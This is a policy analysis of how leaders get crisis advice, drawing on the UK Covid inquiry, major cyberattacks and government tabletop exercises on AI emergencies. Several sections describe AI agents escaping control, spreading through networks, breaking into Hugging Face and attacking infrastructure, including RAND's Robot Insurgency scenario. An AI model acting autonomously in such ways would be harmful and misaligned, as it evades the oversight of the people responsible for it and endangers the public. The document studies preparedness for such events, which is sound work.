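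In autumn 2020 Scotland quickly imposed strict local restrictions and avoided a nationwide lockdown, while England's weaker measures let the virus spread. Sturgeon and a few colleagues were taking many decisions outside the Cabinet, some of them after meetings without formal minutes, so Scotland's speed may not have been due only to her advisers. Hallett considers the Welsh process much better, because the full Cabinet debated decisions and usually agreed. But the Welsh government was advised on October 5 that it needed further restrictions and did not bring in a two-week lockdown until October 23. Three governments are too few to show how the process affects speed in general, but the Welsh case shows that an inclusive process does not guarantee a fast decision.

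A government that relies on one scientific adviser needs a deputy who can do the job. Ian Young, chief scientific adviser to Northern Ireland's health department, was off sick from February 12 to March 23, 2020, when the government needed his advice. He set up the local expert group on April 27, after he returned.

### Remedies for groupthink

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's first report, Hallett's *Module 1 Report*, recommended bringing in people from outside government to challenge official thinking, holding a national pandemic exercise at least every three years and publishing the results, and creating an independent statutory body for emergency preparedness. Such a body could have asked each year why the Cygnus recommendations were unfinished. The second report adds a recommendation for a register of experts willing to serve, with open applications, so that chairs do not have to rely on people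 they know.

The register will be of little use if experts refuse to serve. Most of SAGE's outside members were unpaid, and several suffered abuse. People threatened to cut the throats of Van-Tam's family. Hallett recommends standard terms that cover pay, workload, counselling and security advice. In March 2026 the government replied, in the Cabinet Office's *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report*, that it had already changed its crisis structures after the inquiry's first report.

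A leader who dislikes the main scientific advice can always find a qualified person who disagrees with it, a risk that supporters of outside challenge sometimes overlook. On September 20, 2020, Johnson heard from several dissenting scientists, including Anders Tegnell, Sweden's state epidemiologist, who was known for opposing lockdowns. His government then chose weak restrictions. Hallett's inquiry found that a circuit breaker in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the lockdown that began on November 5. The meeting may not have caused the delay, and hearing the dissenters was still sensible. But challengers should have to examine the same data as the official advisers and answer their objections in front of the leader.

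### What carries over to an AI incident

British officials already expect to use the same system for AI. Stuart Wainwright, who ran the office that supports SAGE, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that the office supplied science advice to the centre of government on whatever the big issue was, and gave AI as an example (*Transcript of Module 2 Public Hearing on 12 October 2023*, 2023).

The pandemic modellers neglected lockdown because they thought politicians might never accept it. Engineers advising on an escaped model could neglect a complete withdrawal for the same reason, unless somebody tells them on the first call that the leader is willing to consider one. Officials could also easily repeat the Treasury's mistake. They can quickly list the hospitals and banks that would lose a model if the government withdrew it, but the harm from leaving it running is much harder to estimate, so they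 may omit it from the briefing.

SAGE's way of reaching agreement would be too slow for a fast-moving AI incident. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that seeking agreement delayed advice by at most two days. With infections doubling every three and a half days, the epidemic would grow by about half in two days. An AI intrusion that doubled every six hours, the rate assumed earlier, would grow 256-fold. Advisers would have to give their separate views on a single call, say how confident they were in each, and leave some disagreements unsettled.

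Widening the membership would also achieve less in an AI incident than in a pandemic. Covid-19 experts mostly worked for universities and public bodies, and rival teams could build their own models and compare results. In an AI incident, much of the evidence is on a developer's servers. Specialists from ten universities would all make the same mistake if they were reading the same faulty company summary. They would need access to the original logs before their different backgrounds could help much.

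Covid-19 had no owner who could switch it off, whereas an AI developer may be able to stop its model within minutes. But no company controlled the main evidence about the virus or stood to lose a product because of what scientists found, as a developer might during an AI incident.

Hallett wants governments to publish expert advice and minutes as early as possible. That is plainly right for a disease, but an AI incident also calls for more caution about openness, because a hacker can read the documents and an escaped AI agent with internet access might. Her recommendation makes an exception for national security, which could cover nearly everything in the first days of an AI incident. Officials should set a date for publishing what they withhold, or the exception could become permanent.

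The inquiry's general advice to act sooner is the hardest to apply. Hallett was investigating an emergency that turned out to be real. The 2009 swine flu proved much milder than many had feared, and a government that had closed schools for months to stop it would have done great harm for little benefit. Withdrawing a single AI model is easier to undo than closing schools. The American order of June 2026 did some damage, but the models were available again within three weeks. A leader can therefore justify withdrawing a model on fairly weak evidence. Cutting power to a region is much more like a lockdown, and a leader would need the kind of estimate that Johnson was still asking for in October 2020 before ordering it.

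## What did major cyberattacks show about crisis advice?

Governments have handled far more cyberattacks than pandemics, and a big attack is in several ways more like an AI incident than a pandemic is. It unfolds in hours, begins on privately owned computers and may have no obvious culprit. Britain faced WannaCry in 2017, and the United States has since dealt with SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the CrowdStrike outage, which was a fault rather than an attack.

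### WannaCry, 2017

WannaCry, which struck on Friday, May 12, 2017, was ransomware, software that attackers use to lock computers and demand payment. Within a day it had infected more than 230,000 computers in at least 150 countries, according to a Europol estimate cited in *Lessons learned review of the WannaCry Ransomware Cyber Attack* (Smart, 2018). The victims included England's National Health Service (NHS), although nobody had aimed the attack at hospitals.

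Hospitals began reporting trouble late that morning. The NHS's technology agency alerted the health department just after 1 p.m., and the Health Secretary, Jeremy Hunt, had a briefing at 5 p.m. The Prime Minister, Theresa May, had issued a statement by 7:24 p.m., according to The Guardian's *NHS services across England and Scotland hit by cyber-attack* (2017). The news therefore reached Downing Street within six and a half hours of reaching the department. It is not public who briefed her.

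That evening a 22-year-old security researcher activated a "kill switch" that stopped WannaCry from locking more computers. The worst was over before ministers met in COBR on Saturday. The Home Secretary, Amber Rudd, chaired the meeting, which began at 2:30 p.m. according to a copy of The Guardian's live coverage saved by News Sniffer. IBTimes India's *Theresa May praises NHS staff reaction after cyberattack* reported that May had to defend her decision not to chair it herself. Her decision seems reasonable, since by then there was little that only a Prime Minister could decide.

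Rudd said after the meeting that the attack had affected 48 of 248 NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, and that all but six were working normally (City AM's *Home secretary*). The National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017) later counted at least 80 affected trusts out of 236, so ministers' first count had missed about two in five.

The auditors also found that nobody had rehearsed a national cyberattack on the NHS. The health department normally led on cybersecurity and NHS England, which oversees the service, led on emergencies. They did not decide until 6:45 p.m. that NHS England would take charge. Meanwhile, hospitals reported the attack to several bodies, including the local police. WannaCry locked 34 trusts out of devices. Another 46 reported no infection but were still disrupted, many because they had switched off their own systems while waiting for advice.

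Smart's review for the health department noted that a cyberattack can be both long and intense, which applies to a leader's advisers as well. Most emergencies are either intense and over within hours, like a train crash, or long and slow, like a strike. NHS England's IT team had no on-call rota, and its staff volunteered to come in on the weekend of the attack. Smart recommended a national rehearsal every year and enough senior people to work in shifts.

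### SolarWinds, 2020

In the SolarWinds operation, Russian spies used a widely sold network management product to get into American government departments and companies. They may have had access from March 2020. FireEye, a security company, uncovered the operation that December because the spies had also broken into its network.

The National Security Council met about the SolarWinds hack on Saturday, December 12, according to a Reuters report quoted in Defense One's *Today's D Brief* (2020). When President Trump first heard about the hack, and from whom, is not public. The National Security Adviser, Robert O'Brien, cut short a trip to Europe to run further meetings (CyberScoop's *White House activates cyber emergency response under Obama-era directive*). On December 15 the council announced a Unified Coordination Group, the temporary body that the 2016 cyber directive provides for (Washington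 Examiner's *National Security Council sets up coordinated government response to SolarWinds hack* (2020)).

The group had three leaders and no overall chief. According to CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)*, the FBI, CISA and the intelligence director's office each ran the part of the work that the directive gives them. An official who had attended an early planning meeting told CyberScoop that there was "no internal jockeying". But eight weeks later Mark Warner and Marco Rubio, who led the Senate's intelligence committee, wrote that the briefings they had received described a "disjointed and disorganized response". In the letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Warner & Rubio Urge DNI, NSA, FBI, and CISA* (2021), they urged the agencies to put their people and equipment under joint control, which the directive allowed them to do by agreement.

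The next day the Biden administration confirmed that a White House adviser, Anne Neuberger, was leading the response. A spokesperson told Cybersecurity Dive that she had already been in charge, but the White House had not announced it or told Congress. If the leaders of the intelligence committee did not know whom to call, a software company with new evidence was unlikely to know either.

Neuberger's appointment gave the response someone with access to the President who could settle disputes between agencies, but it is harder to say how much this improved the work. The White House's *Statement by Deputy National Security Advisor for Cyber and Emerging Technology* (2021) credited the FBI and the Justice Department with narrowing the possible non-government victims from 16,800 to fewer than 100. A President who heard only the first number would have thought the attack was more than 160 times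 as widespread. The investigation had started under Trump, however, so this progress was not all due to Neuberger. GAO's *Hacks Bring New Urgency to Moves by Congress and Agencies* (2022), from Congress's audit office, found that working with companies had made agencies more efficient, but that sharing information with one another was often slow and difficult. Some agencies had also kept too few records for investigators to work with.

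### Colonial Pipeline and CrowdStrike

Colonial Pipeline carried about 45% of the fuel used on the US East Coast. Shortly before 5 a.m. on Friday, May 7, 2021, an employee found a ransom note. Colonial had shut the whole pipeline by 6:10 a.m., without asking anyone in Washington. The company told the FBI later that day, and President Biden received a briefing on Saturday morning. The White House gathered several agencies and chose the Energy Department to lead the response because the danger to the public was a fuel shortage. Elizabeth Sherwood-Randall, the Homeland Security Adviser, and Neuberger explained it to reporters.

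The pipeline restarted on May 12, after days of panic buying. There was no single official inquiry, but a year later the federal pipeline regulator proposed fining Colonial nearly $1 million and said the company's failure to plan for running the pipeline manually had made the national effects worse.

The CrowdStrike outage began just after midnight in Washington on July 19, 2024, when the security company sent its customers a faulty software update. It withdrew the update 78 minutes later, but by then about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said early that morning that the outage was not a cyberattack, and the White House said the same day that Biden had been briefed. CrowdStrike itself gave the most detailed explanation, blaming a mismatch in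 its software and gaps in its testing. A House subcommittee questioned a company executive in September.

| Incident | Who noticed first | When the leader heard | Who briefed the leader | What reviewers found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WannaCry | Hospitals | By that evening | Not public | Unclear leadership and an unrehearsed plan |
| SolarWinds | FireEye | Not public; the National Security Council met on December 12 | Not public | Slow information sharing and missing records |
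| Colonial Pipeline | Colonial | The next morning | Not public | The company had not planned for manual operation |
| CrowdStrike | Customers and CrowdStrike | The same day | Not public | Faulty software and inadequate testing, by the company's own account |

### Who knows first, and why

Companies raised the alarm in all three American cases, partly because of a deliberate policy choice. Neuberger told reporters in February 2021 that the country had chosen "both privacy and security", which limits what the government can see on private networks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But the SolarWinds attackers also breached the government's own departments, and privacy limits don't explain why the government failed to detect them there.

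In Britain, the company BT gave a specific warning on April 24, 2017, almost three weeks before WannaCry. The NHS's technology agency passed on advice the next day but had no power to make hospitals follow it. The agency had inspected cybersecurity at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed. Ministers could have acted on that result long before the emergency.

A company's early knowledge helps a leader only if it is correct. CrowdStrike could quickly say it had not been attacked, because it had caused the problem itself. FireEye knew about the SolarWinds attack because it was a victim, but it could not tell the White House how many others there were.

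### How long does attribution take?

Working out who was responsible took anything from a few hours to several months:

- **CrowdStrike:** The company admitted its mistake within hours.
- **Colonial Pipeline:** The FBI publicly named a criminal group, DarkSide, three days after the attack.
- **SolarWinds:** American agencies said on January 5, 2021, in CISA's *Joint Statement by the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI)* (2021), that the hackers were "likely Russian in origin". That was 24 days after the National Security Council's meeting. The government named Russia's foreign intelligence service, with high confidence, on April 15, as officials explained in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials on Russia* (2021).
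- **WannaCry:** Britain formally blamed North Korean hackers on December 19, 2017, seven months after the attack (Foreign Office (2017)).

Criminals who want a ransom have to contact their victims, and a company that breaks its own customers' computers can hardly hide it, but spies neither make contact nor cause obvious disruption.

The public dates overstate how long a leader has to wait to learn who was behind an attack, though. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre concluded in June that North Korea was behind WannaCry, according to an article saved by News Sniffer, but a minister didn't say so publicly until October. Governments may delay announcements to protect sources or act with allies. Even so, the June conclusion came several weeks too late for Theresa May's first statement or for COBR.

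On December 19, 2020, a week after the National Security Council met, President Trump played down the SolarWinds hack and said that China might be responsible (BusinessWorld's *‘Powerful tradecraft’*). His Secretary of State, Mike Pompeo, had already pointed to Russia. A council spokesman did not answer when reporters asked whether Trump had any evidence that China was involved. An adviser can make sure that a president has seen the agencies' best guess and how confident they are in it, even if the adviser cannot stop the president from speculating.

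### What was left for the leader to decide?

Companies and agencies made the urgent technical decisions in these cases. Colonial's staff shut down the pipeline, its chief executive chose to pay a ransom of about $4.4 million, and CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect SolarWinds products. The leaders mainly had to decide what to tell the public and, later, whether to punish anyone.

A leader's public statements can change how much harm an incident does. During the Colonial shutdown, drivers filling their tanks out of fear made the shortage worse, and Biden asked them on May 13 not to panic. He also said the criminals were probably living in Russia but he did not believe the Russian government was involved. That gave people an explanation without committing him to a confrontation with Moscow. His administration also took practical steps, such as relaxing limits on truck drivers' hours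 so that more fuel could travel by road.

Retaliation for the SolarWinds breach could wait. The United States expelled ten Russian diplomatic personnel in April 2021, partly over the breach, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet Imposing Costs for Harmful Foreign Activities by the Russian Government* (2021). Expelling them in December 2020, when the breach was discovered, would probably have gained little, and a mistake about the culprit would have been difficult to undo. Advisers should therefore keep punishment off the first night's agenda unless an attack is still causing serious harm and a counterstrike might stop it.

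Four cases are a small sample, and none required a leader to decide whether to switch off a technology that millions of people were using. An AI incident could easily require that decision, which would give the head of government a larger operational role than May or Biden had.

### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The United States briefly had a body for learning from major cyber incidents. President Biden ordered the creation of the Cyber Safety Review Board in 2021, and it began work in 2022. Its members came from government and private companies, and it was loosely modelled on the board that investigates plane crashes (Greene, 2025, *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*).

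The board's best-known report, in 2024, was about a Chinese break-in to Microsoft's email service. The board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and that Microsoft knew its public statement about the likely cause was inaccurate but left it uncorrected for months. An adviser who relied on that statement would have misinformed the President.

The board could not compel companies to give evidence, and some of its members worked for firms that competed with those under review. Biden ordered it to start with SolarWinds, but it examined a different problem first and never produced a SolarWinds report.

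In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all members of the Cyber Safety Review Board. The dismissal memo cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources" (SecurityWeek, *DHS Disbands Cyber Safety Review Board*). At the time, the board was investigating Salt Typhoon, a hacking campaign against American telecom companies (SecureWorld, *Disbanding DHS Cyber Safety Review Board*). The Department of Homeland Security also dismissed its AI Safety and Security Board (Axios, *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench*, 2025). In May, Senator Mark Warner and other senators asked for the cyber board to be restored (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2025).

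The government does not appear to have announced a replacement for the board. The 2016 directive still calls for an internal review when a coordination group dissolves, but officials reviewing their own response may be reluctant to criticise the White House. They also don't have to publish their findings. METR and Redwood Research could investigate the Hugging Face break-in only on terms agreed with OpenAI, so a revived board should be able to demand logs from AI developers. It should also examine the advice that reached the President, which the old board's reports on companies' security mostly did not cover.

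### When the attacker is a model

AI's ability to adapt is a bigger change than its speed, since WannaCry spread around the world in a day without AI. WannaCry behaved the same way everywhere, so one researcher could stop it, and a patch that Microsoft had issued in March protected any computer that had installed it. The AI-powered worm in the University of Toronto's 2026 demonstration changed its strategy between devices. With a worm like that, one successful fix would not be enough for advisers to safely tell a leader that the danger was over. They would need to watch for new intrusions and say how long they had gone without finding any.

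Delays inside government also do more harm when an intrusion grows faster. The NHS took more than five and a half hours to settle who was in charge after NHS England's first notification at 1:06 p.m. In that time, an intrusion that doubled every six hours would nearly double, while one that doubled every hour would grow about 50-fold. Hugging Face announced the break-in to its systems three days after it ended, too late for any president to intervene.

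The leader therefore has to make some decisions in advance, above all who may disconnect what without asking. Smart recommended that the NHS's technology agency should eventually be able to cut off an infected organisation or a whole region. Precautionary shutdowns caused much of the disruption in both WannaCry and the Colonial attack, which shows the danger of leaving the decision to each victim. Hospitals that are allowed to disconnect themselves also need quick advice on whether to do it.

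AI could make attacks easier or harder to attribute. OpenAI had records of what its agents had done, so it was able to connect them to the Hugging Face attack a week after the break-in ended. Governments took far longer to formally name the culprits in WannaCry and SolarWinds. Developers could make such a connection within hours if officials asked them all to search their logs. But developers have no such records when attackers run a freely available model themselves. Investigators also often recognise a hacking group by its tools and habits, which will be less distinctive if many groups use the same model.

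If the logs show that a model acted without orders, the usual punishments, such as expelling diplomats, make little sense. They may discourage a foreign spy agency, but they will not stop a model that is still running.

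## What happens when officials rehearse an AI crisis?

Officials have practised choosing between punishing a foreign state and stopping a runaway model, mostly in tabletop exercises run by research organisations. RAND says in *"Day After" AGI Games* that it has run hundreds of simulations. In a typical one, ten to sixteen people meet for two hours. They often play the Principals Committee, while a RAND facilitator plays the National Security Adviser. An expert briefs them on an emergency and they argue about what to recommend. Then they hear how the situation has changed, usually for the worse, and argue again.

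### Robot Insurgency

RAND ran a scenario called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. Smith and colleagues count 50 participants. Seven were current or former principals, meaning officials who had held very senior posts.

| Participants | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current or former principals | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Current or former government staff | 1 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
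| Senior analysts | 10 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 18 |
| Junior analysts | 2 | 4 | 9 | 0 | 15 |
| All | 14 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 50 |

Only the fourth group consisted entirely of people from government. In the third, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts.

The scenario opens with a cyberattack on self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power companies. The attack has killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and an intelligence assessment describes similar attacks around the world. Nobody knows who is responsible. The second turn is set a week later. Investigators have confirmed that AI agents carried out the attack on their own. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. They have not communicated with anyone, and their motives are unknown.

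In the first turn, every group discussed who was most likely to blame, because each answer implied a different policy towards Beijing. An attack by China implied pre-emptive moves, while a runaway AI implied rapid cooperation. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China.

Preparing for war with China when it was not behind the attack would make its cooperation harder to get, because Chinese commanders who see American forces mobilising near Taiwan have little reason to tell Washington what is happening inside their own networks. But a president who tells Beijing which American systems have failed could be helping the attacker see which parts of the attack worked, if China turns out to be responsible.

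The players thought three steps made sense regardless of who was responsible for the crisis: strengthening defences, isolating suspect data centres, and planning how to disable dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. Strengthening defences is the safest of the three. Isolating a data centre could also cut off hospitals and banks that depend on it, so advisers would still have to weigh the damage.

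All four groups of players wanted to know what attacks might come next, and said that not knowing would push them towards more aggressive measures, even disruptive ones. An adviser who can explain which flaw the attackers used, and roughly how many other systems have it, may therefore do more to restrain a leader than one who urges patience.

Every group of players also questioned whether the government could shut down so many machines, and wanted a way to stop only the riskiest. They did not know which infrastructure most needed protection, so they started with the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors. They could not estimate how their emergency measures would affect the economy. Foreign companies had probably made many of the robots, so even a well-organised American shutdown would need help from manufacturers abroad.

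In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics over a wide area. They also wanted someone who could explain what goals a runaway AI might have and how to communicate with it. No regular attendee of the National Security Council has that expertise, so the President would probably have to get it from a developer or a government testing centre.

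Players in only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications networks too. If so, Washington might have no safe way to coordinate with companies or allies. The other groups' failure to raise such a basic point is a good argument for giving advisers a written checklist.

### Cabinets in Germany, the Netherlands and France

Senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France rehearsed a less dramatic emergency. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes one session in each country, with 15 to 20 officials playing cabinet members. RAND Europe developed the exercises with Britain's AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec.

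In the first turn, criminals are using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer has public funding and the government's support, to carry out many cyberattacks. In the second, a competitor releases an equally capable model with few safeguards that anyone can download. Ministers can pressure FlowGPT's developer, but this does little to stop criminals who can run the other model on their own computers.

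The officials had no agreed threshold for escalation, so they spent part of their time debating whether they faced a crisis instead of responding to the attacks. Cyber agencies deal with criminals every day, and a faster series of attacks could look like routine work. The question was a real one, because calling a crisis too early ties up ministers and may alarm the public, but the officials could have settled most of it before the attacks began.

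The ministers also had no reliable way to judge for themselves how dangerous FlowGPT was, so they depended on the developer's voluntary assessment, which might be biased. Because the government supported the company, restricting the model meant admitting a failure of oversight and harming a business that ministers considered a strategic asset. This gave the ministers, like the company, a reason to prefer reassuring answers. An official from the ministry that funded the developer should therefore not be the only person briefing the cabinet.

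Shamir and colleagues suggest that officials could also use funding and government contracts as leverage to get more information from developers. A government would need to make sharing that information a condition of the contract before an emergency, while the company still wants the money.

National agencies in the exercise had no baseline assessment of how exposed infrastructure and government systems were to AI-enabled attacks, so they could not decide what to protect first. The American players had found much the same gap when they asked which infrastructure to unplug. The two sets of exercises agree, which is encouraging, but they are not fully independent because RAND used the same method in both.

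The Europeans made more progress on what to tell the public. They found that giving specific, practical information to the people and organisations most at risk was more useful than a broad warning or silence. They were less sure how much intelligence to share abroad. Sharing it only with a small group of trusted allies is safer, but sharing it more widely, perhaps even with adversaries, could help stop attacks that cross borders.

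### Which advisers would a leader need?

In some AI emergencies, a head of government would need other specialists at least as urgently as AI experts. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic, while governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. The players' top priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. Health agencies would do most of that work, since hospitals would see the same sick patients whether a person or an AI designed the virus.

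AI expertise mattered more when the players discussed what to do next. They debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people and states seeking weapons, and whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only added to it. Before deciding whether a restriction was worthwhile, a president would need to hear from a biologist how hard it is to make such a virus without AI, and from a model tester how much a model helps.

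Technical advice can also determine how much other advice a leader hears. In RAND's Two Moonshots scenario, China announces a $200 billion programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do any intellectual task a person can) within a year. A leading American company then says it has built AGI and asks for direct government support. In *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) found across six runs that players' recommendations depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who believed the first country to reach AGI would gain a major advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing normal government procedures. Those procedures let lawyers, diplomats and economists object, so a mistaken technical claim could shut out the people most likely to question its consequences.

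The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes a simulation in Washington in which participants played separate American agencies and foreign governments, including China's. They received ambiguous intelligence that a leading AI lab might have lost control of a model. Later reports suggested foreign interference and raised the possibility that China had built AGI. The players had to verify these reports and coordinate across agencies with different priorities. In Robot Insurgency, everyone heard the same briefing. The Washington simulation is closer to what a president's advisers would face on the first night of a real incident, when the CIA and the AI company might each know something the other did not.

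One participant, Peter Huang, said afterwards that "there is nothing in place—no plan, no manual". This is an overstatement, because the 2016 cyber directive covers at least the cyberattack part of such an emergency. Huang also doubted that anyone could write a plan for every scenario. He is probably right, but a plan can specify who briefs the President whatever the scenario.

#### Preparing the Canadian prime minister's department

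Canada's Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, co-hosted a full-day workshop on long-term planning in Ottawa on March 26, 2025. Its partner was the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank. About 30 security officials, AI researchers and industry representatives considered five possible futures for 2030, from stalled AI progress to an uncontrollable AI far more capable than people.

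The workshop is weak evidence of how ministers would behave under pressure, but it brought the subject to a department that would help brief the prime minister. In *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota separate "no regrets" measures, which are useful in most futures, from "necessary bets" for particular dangers. The "no regrets" measures include protocols for a coordinated emergency response, and the "necessary bets" include non-digital backup systems that would keep a government working after a loss of control.

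Governments would normally carry out the measures with broad benefits and only prepare the rest. Cass-Beggs and da Mota argue for starting on both, because AI may advance suddenly and acting now has a modest cost compared with the possible harm. That cost is easier to justify for an emergency protocol than for a network of paper-based backups. But their argument does show a weakness in the American players' search for safe steps during the attack, because advisers can recommend isolating a data centre only if someone has already worked out how to do it.

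### When one of the players is an AI

On July 21, 2026, the day OpenAI announced its part in the Hugging Face breach, members of the US House of Representatives played an exercise against an AI opponent. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, organised the exercise and describes it in *Red Kraken*. Lawmakers from both parties played the US government in a crisis over Taiwan set in 2027. An AI agent trained on Chinese military doctrine and more than 150 documented cyber operations played the Chinese government.

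Each side divided its tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and the software that schedules cargo. A side won a target by placing at least three more tokens there than its opponent. The lawmakers spread their defences, while the agent concentrated on West Coast ports and disrupted them for about three to five days. It later targeted commercial software, and finally the data that officials would use to forecast demand and direct supplies.

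The last move is the most relevant to a leader's advisers. A defence secretary might tell the President that ammunition will reach a port by Thursday without knowing that an attacker has changed the shipping data. Someone should be able to confirm the most important figures by telephone.

CSIS also concludes that the game demonstrated how well a trained agent can imitate Beijing, but nobody compared the agent's choices with those of Chinese commanders. The rules favoured a concentrated attack, and an opponent could discover that without knowing any Chinese doctrine. If each side had 30 tokens and the defender put three on every target, an attacker could win five targets by putting six on each.

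*How AI Might Affect Decisionmaking in a National Security Crisis* (Chivvis and Kavanagh, 2024) describes an earlier exercise in which a hypothetical AI adviser proposed military options to technology and regional experts during a Chinese blockade of Taiwan. The experts immediately wanted to know how the system worked and why it made its recommendations. They also wanted to compare its advice with that of the people in the room, so consulting it could have slowed the decision.

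One expert compared the AI to having Henry Kissinger at the table, since less confident officials might hesitate to contradict it. Chivvis and Kavanagh add that the department that builds the system could gain influence over the others. Their workshop took place before AI became a routine tool, and officials who now use it every day may question it less. A chair could reduce the risk of deference by asking advisers for their own recommendations before showing them the AI's.

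### Practising with the companies

The most immediately useful result of an exercise may be a list of contacts. In June 2024, officials and companies, including OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, took part in the first federal simulation of an AI attack. According to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024), the four-hour session helped CISA work out whom to contact at the companies in an AI incident, and the companies learned whom to call in government. These contacts need regular checking because people change jobs and governments reorganise.

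Officials and companies still rehearse together, but not always for an emergency. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a half-day session at the Pentagon on April 27 with 14 senior security executives from companies including OpenAI and Google. Its purpose was to speed up the Army's use of AI agents to defend networks. That could help in a future attack, and the executives and officials now know each other, but learning to use a company's product doesn't teach officials to question the company's account of an accident.

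Curi (2026), in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies are also privately planning for a public backlash. They expect a large event, most likely a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. Much of the planning is about educating members of Congress and shaping the laws that would follow. OpenAI said it runs exercises on many scenarios and does not treat them as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

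In a real crisis, a developer could arrive at the White House with a well-rehearsed argument about regulation while officials were still trying to find out what had happened. Companies are sensible to prepare, and lawmakers will need technical help, but the chair of the meeting should keep regulation separate from the incident until the model is under control.

### How strong is the evidence?

These results all depend on invented facts. RAND's team deliberately emphasised loss of control when writing Robot Insurgency, so the players' concern about it is not evidence that it is likely. The scenario also gives players a reliable answer about the culprit after one week, whereas in the SolarWinds case American agencies took more than three weeks to say publicly that the hackers were probably Russian.

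RAND also wrote the second turn in advance, so the agents spread around the world whatever the players recommend in the first. Researchers can therefore use the exercise to learn what advisers want, but not whether their advice would have worked.

RAND first looked for players among officials whose offices dealt with AI, then added people from other national security agencies. It also invited policymakers who had shown an interest in AI, and people whom other invitees or its own experts recommended. The players were therefore not a random sample of future advisers. People who accept such an invitation probably take the danger more seriously than an average cabinet member, who might also need time during a crisis to learn what an AI agent is.

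Four runs are also a very small sample. Suppose half of all possible groups would ask for a back channel to Beijing. Four randomly chosen groups would all ask for one one time in 16, and three groups one time in eight. With ten groups, as in Viral Uplift, the chance falls to one in 1,024. These figures overstate the strength of the evidence, because the groups were not random and all heard a scenario from the same organisation. The 50 players also do not count as 50 separate opinions, because people in a group influence one another.

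In a two-hour exercise with a dozen participants, each person has about ten minutes to speak, and less once briefings are included. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), a paper on a game about the competition to build advanced AI, notes that longer planning and play produce more detailed findings but do not suit every purpose. RAND chose short sessions that needed no preparation so that it could run them often with different people. That was reasonable, since few senior officials would give up three days. But two-hour sessions cannot show what happens when advisers have been awake all night or hand over to a second shift halfway through an argument.

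Nobody plays the President in Robot Insurgency, so no one rejects the players' recommendation, asks for a third option or calls a friend for a different view. A US–China wargame described in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) comes closer to the experience of advising a President. Experts playing national security officials recommend how to use a new AI-enabled weapon, but the President uses it whatever they say, and a misfire causes Chinese casualties. The players then have to advise a leader whose decision they may have opposed.

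That wargame was also better designed to find causes. The researchers randomly gave each team one of four briefings, which described the weapon as more or less accurate and its crew as better or worse trained. With enough teams, a difference in advice between the briefing groups is likely to come from the briefings. RAND could similarly tell half its groups that China was probably responsible and give the other half no suspect.

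The published findings of Robot Insurgency are based on a notetaker's record of what the players asked for and what their discussion implied would be useful. RAND analysts who had watched the exercise then picked out the main themes. Smith and colleagues report how many groups raised some of the points, but not how many people agreed with them. A request attributed to "participants" could therefore reflect a general view or that of one persuasive former official.

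Outsiders have few ways to check what happens in these exercises. Defense One (2026) reported that journalists had to leave the room during the lawmakers' July exercise so that participants could speak more freely. The Canadian workshop used the Chatham House Rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. Officials are probably more honest under these rules, so the secrecy is worth having. Organisers could still publish anonymous tallies of what each player recommended before and after the discussion.

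### The designers' reply

Rich Girven of RAND, whose team runs such exercises, describes their goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025 the team had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, including one called Cyber Surprise, with more than 1,400 hours of play in total. Smith and colleagues argue that the effects of advanced AI are too uncertain for the government to deal with mainly through laws passed in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, and use the exercises to find out what officials would need in one.

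This answers much of the criticism. A president's advisers should know which power stations to protect first, even if a robot attack on Los Angeles never happens. *Wargames as Data* (2023) argues more broadly that games capture human decisions that computer models leave out, and recommends combining games with other evidence. The incidents of 2026 provide some. When agents broke into Hugging Face, it took days to identify their owner, and officials relied heavily on OpenAI's account, much as the players had feared. There is no public sign that the White House considered retaliating against China, so the hardest choice in Robot Insurgency remains untested.

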